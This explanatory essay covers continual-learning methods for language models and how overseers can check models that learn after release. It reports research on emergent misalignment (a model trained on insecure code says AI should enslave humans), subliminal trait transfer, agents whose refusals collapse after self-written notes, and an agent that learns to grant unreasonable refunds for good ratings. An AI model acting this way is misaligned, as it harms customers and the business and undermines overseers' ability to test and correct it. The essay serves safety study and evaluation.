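*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses that exception. Suppose the firm has 500 old disputes, each with the settlement an experienced clerk wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce the clerk's words. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the student sees only the dispute and writes its own settlement. The teacher also has the clerk's settlement in its prompt as an example, and it gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

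The student thus gets corrections on its own sentences, including the bad ones. A model that trains only on the clerk's sentences gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher's answers are also closer to what the model would have written, so training on them should overwrite less of what it already knows. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples moved the model by 1.26.

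For the test on facts, the researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which could not have been in the training data of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. Some of their questions were directly about an article, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
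|---|---|---|
| No new information | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT was nearly as accurate as having the model read the article, so moving the knowledge into the weights didn't improve accuracy. It did remove the need to search, but the researchers always supplied the right article. With an ordinary search that misses passages, SDFT might have been more accurate than reading. All the articles together would also take up only about a fifth of a current million-token context window.

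The results on skills are more interesting because the test questions came without a supplied answer to copy. SDFT beat the other training methods on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning. A model that learned all three in turn with SDFT kept the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each one as training on the next began. In a separate test, SDFT raised the clinical score of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight model that reasons before answering, from 31.2% to 43.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same short answers cut the score to 23.5% and made the model's reasoning shorter.

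So the weights supplied something that the bare prompt had not. But Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT on these skills only with other training methods, not with putting a few similar solved cases in the prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether the accounts department needs to train on its old disputes or only to retrieve the closest ones.

SDFT forgot much less than ordinary fine-tuning on six tests of general ability, though Shenfeld and colleagues say that some loss remains. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a simplified model of reasoning. In that model, self-distillation changes only a few points on the path to an answer, while ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task. This result fits the earlier eight-method comparison, in which SDFT preserved knowledge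 of old subjects best but did not teach the model facts that had changed.

SDFT needs a model that learns well from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model. It did four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion, the largest size tested. Much bigger models should make better teachers, but they would also need the training less. SDFT takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it could not easily turn a model that answers immediately into one that reasons first.

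### Adapters generated directly from documents

Distilling every new document separately is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to do it in one step. The frozen language model processes a document, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. The hypernetwork is trained on a huge number of documents with questions to produce adapters that make the model answer as if the document were in its context. After this training, a new document needs no training run of its own. The hypernetwork splits a long document into chunks and stacks the adapters it makes from them.

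Making an adapter for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, took less than a second. On questions about short passages, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as the model did with the passage in its prompt. On a test that requires counting and arithmetic over the passage, it scored about 65% as high. Ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions took over ten minutes per passage and still did worse, although Charakorn and colleagues expect that it would have beaten the adapter with hundreds or thousands of questions.

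Storing a document in an adapter makes answering faster, saves memory, and lets the model use texts longer than its context window. Answering from a text of 128,000 tokens took over 12 GB of extra memory when the model had to read it, and less than 50 MB with an adapter. The model could also recover a number hidden in about 40,000 tokens, five times what its window holds. But accuracy falls, and a firm would notice a loss of a sixth or a third. The base model loses no knowledge, since the firm can detach the adapter, but the adapted model may treat every question as if it were about the document. An adapter made from Pellam Freight's file could therefore lead to wrong answers in a dispute with somebody else.

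Charakorn and colleagues tried base models of up to 7 billion weights. In *Internalizer* (October 2026), Devine, Ryan and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, about twenty times the previous record. They first trained their hypernetwork on five small models, then fitted it to the large one in about three days on 64 chips. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the next token of that document correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter.

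This is an advance in scale, but the test is narrow. The model only had to reproduce documents, with the correct preceding words supplied at each step, and the Cartridge experiments showed that the ability to recite a document can be of little use. Beyond the trained length, the adapter barely helped at 8,192 tokens, and at 16,384 it lowered accuracy to between 22% and 25%, far below that of the model with no adapter. Reading a 4,096-token document in context also takes little compute. Devine and colleagues expect adapters to be used mainly alongside the document, to raise accuracy, but they have not yet tested this.

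A 2026 system called LatentSkill turned skill files into adapters for an 8-billion-weight model, which then did better than the same model with the files in its prompt. If this holds for stronger models, it would be a case where weights help more than the text they were generated from. But the result may also reflect how badly small models follow long instructions. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent also revises its generated adapter in response to a supervisor's comments. The text can remain the master copy in such systems, so a firm that changed its approval limit would edit the skill file and regenerate the adapter.

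### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) makes consolidation a regular part of how a model runs. It builds on a design that *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Part of the model is a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. While awake, the model takes in new material and the fast blocks change often. While asleep, it takes in nothing new and processes what it already has.

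Sleep begins with consolidation. Before a fast block's next update can overwrite what it holds, the system adds a small set of new weights to the slower block behind it. It trains only those weights until the updated model behaves as it did before the update. The fast block can then reuse the space it had borrowed. Next, the model "dreams" by writing its own practice material, training copies of itself on it, and learning to write more of the kind that raised the copies' scores. This phase adapts SEAL, an MIT method that lets a model generate its own training data from new information, as MIT EECS explains in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

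In one experiment, models of at most 8 billion weights learned to translate Kalamang and then Manchu. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost most of their gains when Manchu followed Kalamang. The version with three consolidation stages preserved nearly all of the gains, while models using either Cartridges or fine-tuning forgot at least one language. This is good evidence that consolidation helps a small model retain what it learned earlier, though a model with a larger context window might have kept the material for both languages in context.

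In the test on facts, most of the sleep method's gain came from its dreaming phase. The models had to answer questions about a passage they could no longer see. Accuracy was 31.9% with no learning, 33.4% after plain fine-tuning, 46.7% with SEAL and 48.9% with the full sleep method, but 35.7% with the sleep method without dreaming. As with SDFT, the gain came from practice material written while the passage was in view. The full method still scored 46.2% after 200 passages instead of one. The results table has no score for a model with the passage in its prompt, which is the comparison a firm would want.

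Consolidation also raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on the 2025 problems. These modest gains look like ordinary improvement from training.

The closest result to a new ability came from a model with 1 billion weights on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. It solved none when given only the examples in its prompt. In 40 attempts, five on each of eight puzzles, it got 32 right (80%) with sleep and 29 right (72.5%) with SEAL. The researchers had left out puzzles that the standard methods could not solve. Sleep's improvement over prompting is too large to be luck, but its lead over SEAL is only three attempts. GPT-6.2 solves nearly all such puzzles with its weights fixed, so the weight updates supplied an ability that this model lacked because it was small.

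Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, presents the method as a way for models to keep learning facts after their training ends. (Another paper called *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes a different method, which periodically turns recent context into fast-changing weights and then empties the KV cache.) Google's method adds weights at each sleep, which makes old knowledge safer, but the model has to grow or use weights reserved at the start. Behrouz and colleagues tested Google's method on two languages and a few hundred passages, far less than an assistant would encounter in a year of processing invoices.

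## Readable notes, opaque weights and what an overseer can check

If the firm trains the note about Pellam Freight's two shipments into an adapter, it replaces a sentence any clerk can read with millions of unreadable numbers. If the note is wrong, a supervisor can find the sentence and cross it out. To find out what the adapter learned from the note, she has to question the assistant and judge by its answers.

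*Continual Learning in Token Space*, a December 2025 essay by Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, argues for storing what an agent learns as text rather than in its weights. People can read the text, check whether it is right, compare two versions and go back to the earlier one. They can make the agent forget something by deleting it. The memory also works with any model, so a firm can keep it when it changes suppliers. Text also helps with privacy, because a provider that wanted to train its weights on what it learned from millions of customers would have to train a separate model for each, or mix their private data and risk leaking it from one customer to another.

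Letta sells the kind of memory it recommends, but most of these points are plainly true of text files. It is less clear that the files will be useful. In June 2026, Letta itself wrote that models are excellent at using context but do not reliably write notes that help with later tasks, so an agent's memory can get worse over time.

Another advantage of fixed weights is that every copy of a model stays the same, so one safety evaluation can cover them all. In February 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei how stable alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers want) could be across millions of interacting agents. Amodei replied that deployed agents don't learn continuously. He said that plenty can go wrong because the copies meet a huge variety of situations, but that they all have the same weights and are like the same person, which makes alignment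 "a constant thing".

He added that learning on the job would bring new alignment problems, and that he doubted such learning was necessary. He suggested that the world could perhaps keep AI safe by agreeing not to build systems that learn this way. He was sceptical of such a treaty but did not consider it "dead on arrival". Anthropic was nonetheless working on a model that learns on the job.

### How safety tests expire

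A panel at Davos in January 2026 discussed what happens to safety tests when a model keeps learning. Choi argued for mixing training with testing, because a baby learns in real life from its first day. She said that beginners in machine learning are taught to separate the two, and that mixing them is "almost a sin". Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, replied that after enough such learning the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Transformer's article credits that warning to Choi, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) shows that it was Bengio's. Choi answered that a model with a firm grasp of human norms from the start would build everything it learned later on them.

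Developers test a model before release and publish the results, but Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that those results describe the model on the day of the test. If its weights then change every minute, nobody can assume that the results still hold. Current tests and the training that teaches a model to behave acceptably are both too expensive to repeat after each change. Repeating the same tests can even make things worse, because the model may adapt to them.

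Some checks might still work on models that learn continually. Developers can run classifiers on a model's output while people are using it, or attach probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity and need much less computation. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The firm could replace Pellam Freight's name in a dispute with that of another customer with the same terms and record, and see whether the assistant settles it differently. This works even when nobody knows the right settlement. Chan says that researchers have not yet applied these checks to models that learn continually, and that the checks are probably not enough.

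Text memory also weakens Amodei's argument, since copies with identical weights can have very different notes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count learning in the context window, in external stores and in the weights as continual learning. They propose that testers put a system through long simulated stretches of work, pause its learning at intervals and measure how its behaviour has changed. They report no results and name two obstacles. Tiny differences in early experience might grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting, and a deployed system might settle into habits that no simulated run produced.

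### Training data as a guide to behaviour

An overseer who can't read an adapter might read its training data instead, but this works less well than one would expect. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit can cause broad misbehaviour, a result called emergent misalignment. They published it in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

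Researchers trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, also reports a control in which the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in that case, so someone who checked only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

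Researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models, even with the smallest possible adapters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. The measured rates also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and the usual score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

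Emergent misalignment may be more predictable than it first looked. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activity on the harmful training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to draw the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

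This is encouraging, but an overseer would need more. Li, Dai and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after the fact, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They also started from data they knew to be harmful. Their distance measure predicts which questions bad training will harm most, but the firm could not use it alone to determine whether its 500 old disputes are bad training data. Format matters too, since rewriting the same content in another form, such as medical advice as program code, cut the misbehaviour by 52.5% on average.

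In experiments on subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. According to Nature Asia, students also inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The transfer happened mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model.

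Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how fragile this is in open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one test with a teacher model that favored wolves, an untrained student named the wolf 8.9% of the time. The rate was 1.0% after training with a very small adapter, 50.4% with a medium-sized one and 10.3% with a very large one. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student trained with one system prompt and tested with none named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

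They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. That is reassuring about accidental transfer, but most firms would use adapters, and context distillation uses copies of one model as teacher and student. The original experiments also produced the effect reliably in GPT-4.1, through a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI has not described. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers reported more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

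Training can make a model less safe even when the data isn't harmful, so the risk could extend to a firm that trains on ordinary invoices. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they set for themselves, such as coding problems. Every model became less safe, although the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. Two models checked every ten training steps declined gradually. In one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

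### Notes that change more than their words suggest

Text looks much better than weights, and the early evidence on emergent misalignment favoured it. Betley and colleagues did not see emergent misalignment when the bad examples were only in the prompt, as a referee remarked in the journal's *Peer Review File*. But another 2025 study, by Afonin and colleagues, did find it from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

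In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of risky financial advice in the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it questions on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but was 30 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as examples of earlier answers. With advice on extreme sports, the gap was almost 32 points. Several other leading models showed no gap, so this is a weakness of some models rather than a general property of in-context learning.

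The advice was worded identically in both conditions, so a person reading it could not have told which version would do harm. The assistant's file of past settlements could enter its prompt either as records or as examples of how it answers. If some of those settlements were careless, that difference might matter, and it would depend more on the software and the model than on the file's contents.

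Shao, Ren and colleagues found that notes can make an agent less safe even when nobody has put bad examples in them. A coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight model Qwen3-Coder repaired software for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. Before this it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in the prompt it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline had no memory, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having any long block of coding advice in the prompt.

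In a test closer to office work, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60% of cases, the strongest models chose whatever had rated well before, against the interests of the customer or the business. None of the models did so without the history. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut tempting and the models date from 2025.

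The most useful result for a firm came from a simulation in which a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. An accounts assistant could develop the same problem after one generous credit and one grateful email from Pellam Freight.

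Shao, Ren and colleagues suspected that agents rely too heavily on past experience, so they added an instruction that the memories were for reference only. This helped, but left a large gap on both measures. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and bad choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

A sentence in the memory file such as "Customers respond well to quick credits" may be true, and a clerk would read it as an observation, but the assistant might treat it as a reason to issue credits. An overseer can read the file to see what information the assistant has, but finding out how the assistant will act on it partly requires testing.

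Volume is also an obstacle. The earlier estimate of 10,000 tokens of notes a day is about 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading at 250 words a minute. A supervisor could keep up with one assistant and perhaps with five, but a hundred would produce 50 hours of reading a day. Another model can do the reading, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI systems that learn after release, counts this as a real benefit of text. A monitor can inspect everything an agent has saved, and a filter can remove a dangerous item before the agent uses it. But the overseer then relies on the second model's reading, and how that model interprets a sentence is uncertain too.

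### Seeing, understanding, attributing, reversing and testing a change

| Question | Text memory | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Can people see the change? | Yes, if the software keeps old versions | They can see that numbers changed |
| Can they understand it? | The words, though not always their effect | Only through tests and interpretability tools |
| Can they attribute it? | Often, with good logs | Seldom to one training example |
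| Can they reverse it? | One line at a time | One whole version at a time |
| Can they test it? | For one state of the notes | For one version of the weights |

The table assumes notes in ordinary language. A Cartridge is as unreadable as an adapter, so fixed weights do not guarantee a readable memory.

Notes and weights differ most in the cost of tracing an error to its source. Suppose the assistant wrongly credits Pellam Freight with $400. To test whether a particular note caused the error, the firm can delete the note and rerun the dispute a few times for a few cents. If the lesson is instead in an adapter trained on 500 old disputes, the firm has to retrain without some of them. At the $100 a run assumed in the earlier cost calculation, leaving out each dispute in turn would cost $50,000. If a single dispute were to blame, the firm could find it in nine runs, for $900, by halving the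 set each time, but an adapter's habits may come from many disputes together.

In the refund simulation, the researchers had the logs and could locate the cause from a run of ten rounds. Some text memories are harder to trace. If the assistant has merged six old notes into one rule, the firm needs the original notes to see where the rule came from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes that developers of models with changing weights also log the source of each update. Such a log would narrow the search for a cause, but it would not show how the model had generalised from the data.

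The Oxford group argues that an overseer can delete a harmful document, whereas reversing a weight update is like brain surgery. This is a fair comparison for a single lesson, because nobody can remove one lesson from an adapter on its own. Letta also argues that models are too large to store a copy for every update, but this objection is weak for adapters because they are small.

Deleting a note is cleaner, because the model's weights never changed. But deletion doesn't recover the $400, and other notes or summaries written while the bad one was in use may still repeat its conclusion. If several assistants share one store, adding a bad note affects all of them at once, and so does deleting it.

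Text has the least advantage over weights when it comes to testing. If the firm retrains its adapter once a month, it can test the same system all month, but an assistant that edits its notes after every task changes slightly throughout the day. The firm can limit this by having the assistant propose notes during the day and adding them to the live memory only after a nightly check. Weight updates can follow the same routine. For testing, how often a system changes and how many separate copies of it change matter as much as where the changes are stored.

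The Oxford group's other proposals suit either kind of memory. A regulator could limit how far a system may move from its tested state, with an automatic new test if it exceeds the limit. Developers could also keep the parts that hold safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. This separation is easy when the system learns through text, since the original training stays in the fixed weights, but Shao, Ren and colleagues' coding agent shows that notes can still override that training.

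### What interpretability tools can find in the weights

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity, already gives some insight into weight changes. Nief and colleagues switched an adapter on and off at different words of the prompt. The adapter produced most of the subliminal preference when it was on only at the word "Qwen", the model's name in its system prompt, and very little when it was on everywhere else. In all but the larger adapters, the strongest pattern in the weights was enough to produce most of the effect.

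*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, present before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data all engage. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights after training left the tendency in place. This suggests that an overseer gains more from watching the training run than from trying to repair the model afterward.

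Li, Dai and colleagues found less in common between datasets. The internal pattern they extracted from a model trained on bad medical advice was similar to the one from bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical) but not to the one from insecure code (−0.04). When they used the insecure-code pattern to suppress misbehaviour in the medical model, the misbehaviour increased. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different data. Either way, a detector built on one kind of bad training can't yet be relied on to detect the effects of another.

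The Oxford group suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. If researchers knew the 50 or so internal features a model uses to refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update with little effort, and perhaps detect a problem before the behaviour changed. The group says that mature methods for this do not exist, since current tools describe a network whose weights are fixed.

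These tools work best when the researcher already knows what to look for, such as a fondness for wolves or an evil tone. The firm would want to know whether its adapter has become unfair to Pellam Freight, and no one has a ready-made detector for that. The firm would also need access to the model's internals, which only the developer has when the model is closed.

### Whether good notes reduce the demand for weight updates

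*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the worst case to be updates that nobody can read and that can change a model without limit after it has been tested. It argues that AI companies are somewhat unlikely to sell such agents to the public, especially if readable methods can handle most office jobs. That could change if somebody releases an open model with unlimited weight updates that is much more capable, because companies will be under pressure to match it. The essay also takes seriously Byrnes's view that founding new fields requires changing weights. If he is right, companies might keep such agents for their own research and sell tested snapshots.

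For the accounts department the argument is fairly strong, because its files change too often for training to be worthwhile and notes cover most of what is specific to the firm. The bank with 10,000 uses a day would train to reduce cost, and better notes do not remove that reason. They may even make training easier, since a well-kept memory is a good start on a training set. Letta expects agents eventually to consolidate their text memories into weights. If the bank keeps the notes as the master copy, its overseers can at least compare the model's behavior with what it was meant to learn.

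Companies would give up little by signing the treaty that Amodei mentioned to Douthat if fixed weights and notes did nearly everything that customers pay for. A company that believed the hardest research needed weight updates would have the most reason to refuse.
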